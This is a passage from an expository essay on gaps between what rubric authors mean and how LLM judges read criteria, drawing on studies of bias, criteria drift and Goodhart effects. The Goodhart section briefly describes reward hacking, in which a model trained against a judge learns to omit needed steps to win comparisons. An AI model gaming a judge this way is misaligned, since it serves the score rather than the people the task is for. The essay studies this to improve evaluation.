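# Gaps between what a criterion's author means and how a language-model judge reads it

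## Criteria, judges and the distance between what was meant and what is scored

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the outputs of other models against instructions in ordinary language. Someone writes criteria for a good output, such as "helpful", "harmless" or "concise", and the judge applies them to score an output or pick the best of several. Developers use these judgments to compare models, to select training examples, and as the reward when they train a new model. The method lets people state goals they could not have programmed, but in practice an output counts as concise if the judge treats it as concise.

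A criterion is a sentence or phrase that states such a goal. A rubric is a set of criteria, sometimes with weights, that a judge applies to one output or to a pair. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that the word comes from educational measurement. Like school rubrics, rubrics for language models vary in how finely they divide the judgement. Some require one overall judgement, some a score on each of several dimensions, and some a series of yes-or-no answers. The author of a criterion is the person or group whose intention it should express. The operator, who is often also the author, deploys the system and chooses the wording its judge receives.

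### What a judge receives and returns

Before language-model judges, developers scored generated text with fixed metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference answer. Most questions people ask a chat assistant have no reference answer, or have many good ones. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that similarity metrics fail on such questions and that human rating is slow and expensive. They tried GPT-4 in place of human raters and found that it agreed with them more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Because they measured agreement on which answer people preferred overall, their result doesn't show whether a judge interprets a particular word in a criterion as its author does.

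Zheng and colleagues described the formats still in use. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. In both formats, the operator can add a reference answer for the judge to check against. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many systems because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the operator changes the judge model.

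The criterion is only one part of the prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a documentation scheme for judges, lists the others: a role, instructions, definitions of the criteria, reference material, the input and the output format. Operators can leave out any of these, including the definitions. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity" without defining any of the three.

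When a rubric has several criteria, someone has to combine the verdicts. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the usual formula. For a prompt x and an output y, the judge returns v(x, y, c) = 1 if it finds that y satisfies criterion c, and 0 if not. The score is the weighted sum over all K criteria:

s(x, y) = w₁·v(x, y, c₁) + w₂·v(x, y, c₂) + … + w_K·v(x, y, c_K)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The author chooses the criteria and the weights. The function v is the judge, and the author does not write it. One can set the weights to three decimal places and still not know what a 1 stands for.

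### From intention to effective objective

The operator of a hypothetical support desk is tired of rambling replies and gives the judge the single criterion "prefer the more concise reply". The operator means that a reply should contain no words the customer does not need. A customer asks how to move an account to a new phone. One reply says to sign out on the old phone, install the app on the new one and sign in there. The judge prefers the other reply, which is shorter because it leaves out the signing out, even though the login on the new phone will fail without that step.

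The judge hasn't obviously malfunctioned, since it picked the shorter reply and "concise" can mean short, but the operator would have picked the other. This is a reading gap, a difference between the verdicts the author would give under a criterion and the verdicts the judge gives under the same words. The gap depends on their verdicts, not on how they define the word. A judge can define "concise" oddly without doing harm if it picks the replies the operator would pick, and it may pick the wrong ones even when it repeats the operator's own definition.

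The operator has an intention and writes a criterion to express it. The judge interprets the criterion and issues a verdict. Many verdicts together form an effective objective, which is what the judge rewards in practice, whatever the criterion says. Measurement theory has a similar sequence. Chehbouni and colleagues take theirs from the social scientists Adcock and Collier, who move from a background concept (everything a term might mean) to a systematized concept (the one definition chosen), then to indicators and finally to scores. In that scheme the judge is the indicator. An author looking for a fault will usually want a finer division that separates the criterion's wording from the judge's reading of it, because a new sentence may fix the wording without changing the reading.

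A criterion can leave out something its author meant. The support-desk operator never wrote that a reply must keep every necessary step, presumably because it seemed too obvious. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) states that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. A capable judge might supply the missing condition unprompted, but then the criterion's author is relying on the judge's guess.

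Readers, including human ones, can also disagree about a criterion whose text is complete. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a single but unusually clean example, a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right result on both sub-questions but did not name the section of the law it relied on. Three Bar Council examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. They agreed that the result was correct but differed over what the omission meant under the grading regulation, which does not settle the question. Three language-model judges took another view, crediting the reasoning but lowering the answer by one tier for the missing section number.

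Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found the same kind of division on a larger scale, again among people. They used a dataset in which human raters had scored pairs of responses on separate criteria and also given an overall preference. They applied one fixed rule to the criterion scores, under which a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they used a rater's own scores, the winner contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other raters instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. The rule was the same, so the added disagreement came from how different people scored the same criteria.

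Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared four automated judges with human labels on seven datasets graded on ordered scales. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For learner essays, average agreement was 0.38 among judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six of the seven datasets, every judge also graded lower, on average, than the people had. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. But the labels are also noisy, and the raters worked from each benchmark's original instructions while the judges read a rewritten rubric, so these factors could also explain the results. Whatever the cause, getting the same verdict from three judges does not confirm that they read the criterion as its author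 intended.

After reading the criteria, the judge still has to reach a verdict. If one criterion favours the first reply and another favours the second, the rubric may not determine a winner, but a judge told to name one will often do so anyway. Chance and irrelevant cues also affect the verdict at this stage.

Finally, a judge's verdicts taken together can reflect a different standard from the one the author wrote, even when no single verdict is wrong. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses a 100-point Korean writing rubric that awards 10 points for spelling whenever errors stay below 1% of the words. All of the study's LLM ratings reached that maximum, so the criterion had no effect on how those cases ranked against each other. In the support desk example, length can count for more than the author intended. If the judge picks the shorter reply nearly every time two replies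 differ in length, the effective objective is brevity.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

A judge may read a criterion differently from its author because a word in it is ambiguous (it has several distinct meanings) or vague (it has one meaning with no sharp boundary). Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, illustrate ambiguity with "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and vagueness with "tall", which refers to a single property but no particular height. If the author of a criterion had reputational harm in mind and the judge takes "harmful" to mean physically dangerous, the judge will pass a post that the author would reject, such as one that falsely calls a restaurant owner a thief.

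Even when everyone agrees that "harmful" covers damage to reputations, someone still has to decide whether a mildly embarrassing anecdote is bad enough to count. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that many words are both ambiguous and vague. "Concise" is mostly vague, because no word count marks where a reply stops being concise. Forty words are concise for a refund procedure but too many for opening hours. The support desk example shows that "concise" can also be ambiguous, meaning either "short" or "without waste". These two senses agree on most replies and differ exactly when the shorter reply leaves out something useful.

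Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly treat ambiguity and vagueness together because the two are entangled. That seems fair for their purpose, which is to describe what people lose when a model settles on one of several legitimate meanings (they call this ambiguity collapse). But someone who has to rewrite a criterion has reason to separate them. Stating which sense is meant resolves ambiguity, while vagueness calls for some indication of where the line falls, which a definition may not provide. An operator who adds that "concise means brief" has replaced one vague word with another, and in this case has also endorsed the wrong sense.

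### Errors that are not reading gaps

A wrong verdict can come from random error rather than a misreading. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same judge may give different verdicts on identical input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges scored the same responses to 29 questions fifty times, and about 45% of the variance in their scores came from differences between runs. Current judges look steadier, at least when they choose between two answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each of their original prompts twice to five 2026 language models, which repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on questions ranging from code to role play.

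Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but does not close a reading gap. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gives perhaps the clearest evidence of the difference. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays at least three times. Averaging one or two runs was enough to make a judge's score reproducible, yet the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, a difference that more runs would not remove. All twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56), so the spread was not visible in the statistic that people most often report. An operator who runs the support-desk judge ten times and gets ten identical verdicts has learned that the judge is consistent, but all ten verdicts may be wrong.

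Biases are another class of error. Like reading gaps, they are systematic, but they have nothing to do with the criterion. The best-known is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases after they swapped the order of two answers, and an early Claude model did so in 24%. The answers were so alike that people might have struggled too. Lukassen and colleagues separated this bias from chance by subtracting the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is sent again. After that correction, swapping changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for the judges from 2026.

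It is too early to call the problem solved. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Many chose the sound design in one order and the flawed one in the other, and they were usually right when the sound design came first. In these cases, the explanations given with the correct choice usually identified the flaw, 92% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. So a model that could find the flaw still chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. The task is harder than ordinary answer comparison, and some of the models are older than those Lukassen and colleagues tested. It is unclear which difference matters more.

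If the order of the replies changes a verdict, that is clearly a bias, because no sensible criterion mentions order. A preference for short replies is harder to classify. It is a bias if the criterion is "prefer the more accurate reply", but if the criterion is "prefer the more concise reply", it may be either the judge's reading of the criterion or a habit the judge would show under any criterion. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 language-model judges marked down a better answer after someone padded it, although the prompt told them to ignore length. The support-desk operator therefore cannot tell from one verdict whether the word "concise" led the judge to pick the truncated reply. The operator could run the same pairs without the criterion. If the judge still picks the truncated reply, the wording is probably not the main cause.

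### Goodhart effects

A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure stops tracking the goal it stood for once something is selected or trained to score well on it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audits of British universities.

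In 2009, for example, New Zealand's government required that 95% of emergency patients be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) followed four hospitals and found real improvements in how they handled patients. It also found staff recording departures before patients had left, and moving patients to short-stay units to meet the time limit. Of the patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about a tenth should show exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24%. Gaming grew after the hospitals had made the real improvements, when it had become easier to improve the recorded figures than to improve care.

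A judge's verdicts are a measure in the same sense. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that when an AI judge supplies the reward, the target is another model's approximation of what people value. A reading gap can exist without any Goodhart effect, and can be nearly harmless until someone optimises against it. Suppose that only one pair in two hundred of the support desk's ordinary replies differs by a missing step. The judge's reading of "concise" then produces one bad verdict in two hundred. If the operator trains a model to win those comparisons, the model can learn to leave out steps, and replies with missing steps become common.

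## Working out what the author means before writing the criterion

Finding a reading gap requires comparing the judge's verdicts with the author's own, but authors often haven't decided what they want when they write a criterion. The support-desk operator, for example, may not have considered whether a reply could be too short until one arrived with a step missing.

People who label training data ran into this problem well before language-model judges existed. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called it concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. For example, someone sorting emails into spam and not spam may change their idea of spam along the way, so that their later labels no longer match their earlier ones. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that writing complete instructions in advance often takes prohibitive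 effort, even for concepts that seem simple.

### How grading changes the criteria

The best-known evidence about judges comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which describes a tool called EvalGen and a study of nine practitioners using it. The user starts with a prompt and a set of its outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests pass-or-fail criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either as Python code or as grading prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. The tool keeps the candidate that best matches those grades and shows the match on a report card. Users who prefer to see outputs before criteria can start by grading at least five outputs.

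The matching score combines two numbers. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that they also fail:

alignment = 2·C·(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

In a test on product descriptions, the chosen checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%. The alignment formula treats the user's grades as correct, but Shankar and colleagues found that the grades, and the standards behind them, kept changing.

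The study's nine participants had all built products or company systems with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for one task, in which GPT-3.5 extracted and described up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags. Six participants started by asking for suggested criteria, one by writing a criterion, and two by grading.

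Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. Sometimes they wanted to add a criterion for a new kind of bad output, and sometimes they changed what an existing criterion required. Two participants wanted the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output containing an entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. One of them also gave two bad grades to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

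Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade some outputs before they know what their criteria are. The study also found that some criteria depended on the particular outputs participants saw, which makes it harder to finish the criteria before evaluating. The two participants would have had no reason to relax "all" to "most" if the model had reliably extracted proper nouns. Two authors who start with the same intention could therefore end up with different standards if they look at outputs from different models.

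The hashtag criterion shows how drift and misreading can overlap. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not extract Nike at all. Another accepted Nike in the list as long as the # sign was gone. Both received the same code, which looked for the # character and matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. Further grading could not fix the mismatch because all the candidate checks missed the first participant's meaning in a similar way. That participant had only arrived at the stricter meaning after grading several outputs, so the original wording was very unlikely to express it.

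### Learning, noise and fatigue

Later studies have found much the same thing. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, gave twelve practitioners a tool for scoring texts such as essays and résumés, and nine had some version of the problem. One wondered whether the criteria would ever be exhaustive. Another knew that something needed to change but not how to phrase it. Three of the researchers had also worked on EvalGen, so this support isn't fully independent. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of another criteria-writing tool, some participants revised their criteria to be more specific, while others broadened them.

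In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for three tasks each from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading three outputs. The experts' criteria changed despite their experience. The dietitians, who averaged twelve years in practice, at first wrote no criteria about whether a reply was easy to understand, but wrote about four each after reading the outputs. One dietitian made a more clearly professional addition, a criterion excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling, after an output recommended both for weight loss.

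But the criteria also became more alike across groups once everyone had read the same outputs, and many described features those outputs already had. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting, where people fit their criteria to the sample in front of them. For example, a dietitian may have learned that clarity matters, or may have liked one clear reply. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could also be overfitting, since a standard based on flawed outputs may excuse their flaws.

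Some apparent drift is inconsistency. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, has a simple check for this. Two annotators labelled examples of the habit, partly for whether they were annoying, and 80 items came up a second time without warning. One annotator kept 61 labels and the other 67, so a fifth of the labels changed on the same text by the same person. If a standard has moved, the changes should mostly run one way. The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. The second switched to it twice and never away, which is too few to tell. But on one group of items, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, and the rate was flat within each batch. The annotator had labelled the batches on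 different days, so the standard seems to have moved between sessions.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of learning. In the study, 25 annotators labelled 30 dialogues for manipulation and other social influence, then about 174 more, then the original 30 again. On the second pass, psychologists and communication experts listed 3.27 consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28, while the non-experts barely changed. A question-and-answer session after the first round may explain part of the gain. Agreement between annotators on which techniques a dialogue contained hardly changed (0.32 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect). This matters if a team writes the criterion, because practice may not bring its members closer to agreement.

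People can also get worse at grading as they do more of it. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds in which people rated chatbot answers. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also conflated criteria that were supposed to be separate, such as correctness and relevance. The tasks and the rating forms changed between rounds, so fatigue is only one possible cause. Whatever the cause, an author's latest verdict is not necessarily the truest one.

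Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, and compare them to legal standards that courts keep reinterpreting as new cases arrive. They may well be right, but 40-minute sessions are too short to show it. Their study does support the weaker claim that a change in the outputs can reopen a question the author thought was settled, which an operator should expect when switching to a new model.

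### When the author is an institution

If one person wrote a criterion, an operator can ask them what they meant. An institution's criterion may have no such person behind it, and the people who apply it may hold firm but different views of what it means. For example, three certified Thai bar examiners scored the same answer 1, 7 and 8. The exam was a mock, but the examiners had written the questions and official answers themselves and used the Bar Council's real marking regulation.

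The regulation asks whether the conclusion matches the official answer and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns the following scores:

| Reasoning | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Some | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

It does not define these words. The disputed answer correctly concluded that a supplier could claim the price of some refrigerators from a company. The candidate discussed good faith but cited the general rule instead of the decisive provision, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. The strict examiner held that reasoning without the decisive citation was unusable. The other two held that the candidate had made the legal point and only failed to name its source. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* treats both readings as consistent with the regulation.

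The examiners disagreed consistently about this omission. Three answers had it, and the strict examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. On ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners' agreement was 0.75, the same as that of three leading language-model judges. So the examiners shared most of a standard but disagreed about how heavily to penalize this omission.

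Those three judges gave the disputed answer middling scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The study then tested 26 models in all, and I count 16 whose average over the three disputed answers fell between 6 and 8, the range of the two lenient examiners. Four averaged slightly below that range and two slightly above it. Three more fell between the lenient examiners and the strict one. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict reading, with scores of 1 and 0.5 on two of the answers, but it gave the third 5.5. Larger or more expensive models did not score closer to the strict examiner.

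An operator who picks the judge that agrees best with the examiners' average will tend to get the lenient reading, because two of the three examiners hold it. This can happen even if nobody at the Bar Council chose that reading, and appointing one different examiner could have reversed the majority.

The study does not show that the Bar Council lacks a view. The researchers deliberately kept the examiners from calibrating with one another beforehand, and they report no ruling from the committee responsible for the regulation. A sentence from that committee might settle the question. Without one, reading the text more closely won't reveal which score is right. This rating indeterminacy, where more than one verdict on the same output is defensible, also makes it harder to measure the judge.

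### Pinning the intention down

The easiest step is to name the decision the word will be used to make. For the support desk, the decision is which of two replies a customer should receive. On that basis, a reply that leaves the customer locked out can't win, however short it is. In their LLJ Cards, Chehbouni and colleagues ask for a description of desirable behaviour. They also suggest considering what the system must not do, which people often find easier to describe. Naming the decision may take only a conversation. It rules out gross misunderstandings but doesn't clarify where a full reply becomes a wordy one.

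To find that line, the author needs to grade outputs before settling the wording. Drafting a first set of criteria from the task alone, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend for experts, lets the author see later what the outputs changed. Their participants spent about ten minutes per task on this and another fifteen reading outputs and revising. The sample of outputs should be varied. Chehbouni and colleagues advise combining random cases with difficult ones, which for the support desk are pairs in which the shorter reply leaves something out. Including outputs from several models helps avoid criteria that fit only one model's habits.

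I know of no tested answer to how many outputs someone should read before choosing criteria. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20. The annotators in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues needed about six minutes per dialogue for a long questionnaire, and at that rate 20 outputs would take two hours. A thumbs up or down takes far less time, but it doesn't record which criterion an output failed, and three EvalGen participants struggled to hold all their criteria in mind at once. Repeating a few items unannounced on another day adds little work and helps to separate a change of mind from noise. But no sample of today's outputs will contain everything a later model might write, particularly a model trained to get high scores from the judge.

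While grading, the author should write down each borderline case with its verdict and the reason for it. The Thai scores alone show a disagreement, but the written comments were needed to explain it. The support-desk operator might record that one reply failed because it omitted the sign-out step, without which the new login breaks, and that another passed although it omitted the greeting. Those reasons also help in judging a reply that omits a safety warning, whereas the verdicts alone might not. This step demands the most attention on the cases that are most tiring to judge. It also never finishes, because a reason that settles one case may leave the next one open, and Chang and colleagues' warning about complete guidelines applies here too.

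The last step is to record the concept separately from its wording. The LLJ Cards have one group of questions about what the user is trying to evaluate and another about the criteria that express it, including what those criteria miss and whose values they contain. The support desk's record might look like this:

- **Concept:** the reply contains everything the customer needs to complete the task, and nothing else.
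- **Current wording:** "prefer the more concise reply".

If the judge picks the truncated reply, the operator keeps the concept and changes the wording or adds a rule, which later sections call rule refinement. If the operator decides that a friendly greeting is worth its extra words after all, the concept itself has changed, and any earlier grades that depended on it need to be reviewed. When the operator records only the criterion, both edits look like the same kind of rewording. Chehbouni and colleagues explicitly allow for revising the concept as well as the criteria, and ask users to state when they will stop revising.

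Keeping such a record requires a paragraph and a dated note for each change. It does not remove the underlying difficulty, because the concept is also written in ordinary language and has its own borderline cases. If several people have a say, the record also has to state who decides between them, or it will only preserve their disagreement. Chehbouni and colleagues drew their questions from earlier literature and report no trial of whether using them narrows reading gaps, so the case for this step is that it makes mistakes easier to trace.

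Authors sometimes have a good reason to leave a criterion open. Szymanski and colleagues found that some participants deliberately kept criteria broad to mark cases that people should discuss. This works for a human panel, but a judge given the same criterion will usually return a verdict without any discussion, so an author who wants one has to send those cases to a person.

### Can a judge misread an author who has not decided?

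One could object that this undermines the idea of a reading gap, because the judge can't get the author's verdict wrong if the author hasn't settled on one.

I think the objection is largely right about the disputed Thai answers, at least until the committee rules. It is hard to call a score of 5.5 a misreading of a regulation under which certified examiners award both 1 and 8. But authors who are undecided about some cases are rarely undecided about all of them. The Thai examiners mostly agreed on the other answers, and the support-desk operator would reject the truncated reply on sight, despite never having thought about such a reply before. A reading gap concerns the verdicts an author would give, and those can be firm before the author has put the standard into words.

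Drift makes the objection harder to answer, because the verdict an author would give can depend on when someone asks. The two EvalGen participants would have failed an output containing one common noun before they graded, but passed it afterwards. A judge that passes such an output is wrong by their earlier standard and right by their later one. It seems sensible to me to say whose verdicts a reading gap refers to and when they gave them. The gap is then relative to a person and a date, but one can still measure it.

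A gap can also close for a bad reason. If an author relaxes a standard until it fits what the model produces, agreement with the judge may rise even though the judge has not changed. One check is to ask the author to defend the new standard to somebody who has not seen the outputs. Suppose the new standard is that most entities should be proper nouns. The author could defend it by saying that an occasional common noun does no harm. If the only reason is that the model can't manage proper nouns every time, the new standard is a concession, which the author may have good reason to make but should record as one.

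In the remaining cases, the author really has no view. The judge will still return a verdict, and once the system is in use, that verdict becomes the decision. If a law school marked practice papers with one of the lenient judges, its students could learn that they need not name the decisive section, and one of them might later score 1 from the strict examiner for leaving it out.

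## Finding out how a judge reads "helpful", "harmless" and "concise"

An author who has decided what "concise" means still has to find out how the judge interprets it. The judge's own definition won't settle this. Researchers have mostly inferred the interpretation from the judge's verdicts. Some have the judge score several qualities separately and check which scores correlate with its overall choice. Others change one aspect of a reply and see whether the verdict changes, or compare the judge's stated reasons with those of people who assessed the same reply.

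### "Helpful"

A support reply might be helpful because it solves the customer's problem, does exactly what the customer asked, covers what the customer will probably ask next, or is friendly and easy to follow. A good reply to an easy question does all four. But a warm, neatly formatted reply that sends the customer to the wrong menu is helpful in the last sense and not the first.

Studies usually ask a judge which answer is better overall, and rarely give it the word "helpful" alone. A judge with no definition of "helpful" is probably answering much the same question. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined what went into that overall choice using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. They changed the instructions to ask the judge for an overall preference and for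 separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. They counted completeness, conciseness and style as parts of helpfulness, and didn't tell the judge how to weigh the five criteria.

Across four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average correlations with the overall score were:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
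| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A model's style score was nearly interchangeable with its overall score. This helps explain why a small fine-tuned model that answered every question in a wordy, didactic and blandly polite way ranked above GPT-4.

The correlations can't show that style caused the preference, since models that write well may also answer more fully. So Feuer and colleagues edited the top model's answers in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Making the answers bland and repetitive lowered the score by 8%, changing one important fact in each by 13%, compressing them as far as possible by 63%, and making them sarcastic by 96%. Feuer and colleagues read the mild penalty for wrong facts as a sign of how much weight the judge gives to accuracy. It could also mean that the judge failed to detect the errors, which would call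 for a more knowledgeable judge rather than a clearer criterion.

The figure of 0.999 also needs some care, because it compares models' total scores and not single verdicts. In a later paper on the same benchmark, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, went back to the single verdicts. They tried to predict each overall verdict o from the judge's own five criterion scores, f₁ to f₅:

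o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + error

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interacted. Even with those terms, the scores left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. The figure was 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, and it rose to about 90% when they turned DeepSeek's reasoning off. But after they converted the verdicts into the benchmark's usual ranking scores, the simple formula explained almost all the variance. Adding up many verdicts had hidden how loosely each one followed the criteria. The 2024 correlations are therefore good evidence of how judges rank models, but much weaker evidence of why a judge picked a particular reply.

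Some of the unexplained variance is legitimate. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered in the domain, so a judge could properly give correctness more weight for code than for a poem. A formula with fixed weights would not explain that variation.

In the 2025 paper, scores on most of the five criteria correlated with one another above 0.93. An answer that scored high on one criterion tended to score high on the others, so a separate "correctness" score may partly reflect the judge's overall rating of the answer.

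In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by asking about one attribute at a time. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose the better answer and, in separate calls, the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy or factual accuracy. Seven people also assessed 23 of the pairs. The table shows how often two judges, or two people, agreed.

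| Who judged | Which answer is better | Which answer has more of an attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models, all pairs | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 21 models, 11,524 disputed pairs | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| Seven people, 23 selected pairs | 62.1% | 92.3% |

In one case, the judges compared two answers about a home workout. Two small models had a strong position bias and are left out here. The other 19 judges all rated answer B more specific, and the 18 with a stable view rated answer A more insightful. Overall, eight chose A and eleven chose B, because they disagreed about which of these differences mattered more.

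Judges may differ in how they perceive attributes as well as in how they prioritize them. Cao and colleagues found that judges agreed more on attributes than on winners, but they counted an attribute only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped. This left about a quarter of the comparisons. When they used a single reading of each attribute instead, the 19 judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7%, so the gap disappeared. Agreement was also weak on some of the most important attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate in only 64% of the comparisons that counted.

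The evidence from people is narrower. The researchers picked cases that made the differences easy to inspect, had people choose the better answer first, and then asked about only two or three attributes per pair. The result shows that people can also agree on what distinguishes two answers while disagreeing on which is better, but not how often this happens or whether they would agree with the models.

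Cao and colleagues then estimated how strongly each attribute predicted each judge's choices. Correctness of the final answer and quality of strategy counted in an answer's favour for all 19 judges, and on average each carried more than three times the weight of a typical attribute. Formatting carried less than half the typical weight. This looks better than the 2024 results, although the pairs were different and the 87 attributes include no single measure of style. Individual judges varied, with empathy outweighing correctness for Gemma-3-27B and formatting carrying the most weight for Mistral-Small-24B. If an operator writes only "helpful", a current judge will probably read it as something like "correct and sensibly approached", but the rest of the reading depends on the judge.

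### "Harmless"

A reply can be harmless because nothing in it is offensive or dangerous to read, because it refuses a dangerous request, because it carries suitable warnings, or because nobody will come to harm by following it. A support reply that tells a customer to switch off two-factor authentication and leave it off is harmless in the first sense but not in the last.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, broke safety into six yes-or-no questions and had six judges answer them about GPT-4o-mini's responses to two sets of prompts. One set had 56 prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects. The other had 300 prompts that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whether to grant a loan. The researchers also machine-translated the responses into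 five languages. The next table gives the six judges' agreement on the English responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Question about the response | Violence and crime | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.52 | 0.54 |
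| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The judges agreed most on whether a response was a refusal, which is easy to see in the text. The score of 0.40 for refusals among the advice responses is misleadingly low. The judges gave the same answer 99.8% of the time, but hardly any of those responses were refusals, so correcting for chance lowers the score a lot. On whether financial and similar advice was safe, they agreed no more than would be expected by chance.

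Much of that disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice responses unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges passed most of them. The prompt's definition of unsafe content included "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences", so Haiku's reading was at least as close to the text as the majority's. A majority vote of the six judges would have discarded it.

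A single judge can also switch between readings. One prompt gave a Nairobi woman's financial details and asked for her credit score range. The one-sentence response predicted 700 to 750. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the English version safe because it contained nothing harmful or inappropriate. It rated the Hindi translation unsafe because the response gave a definitive answer in a regulated field with no explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of this judge's verdicts and found it better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing omissions.

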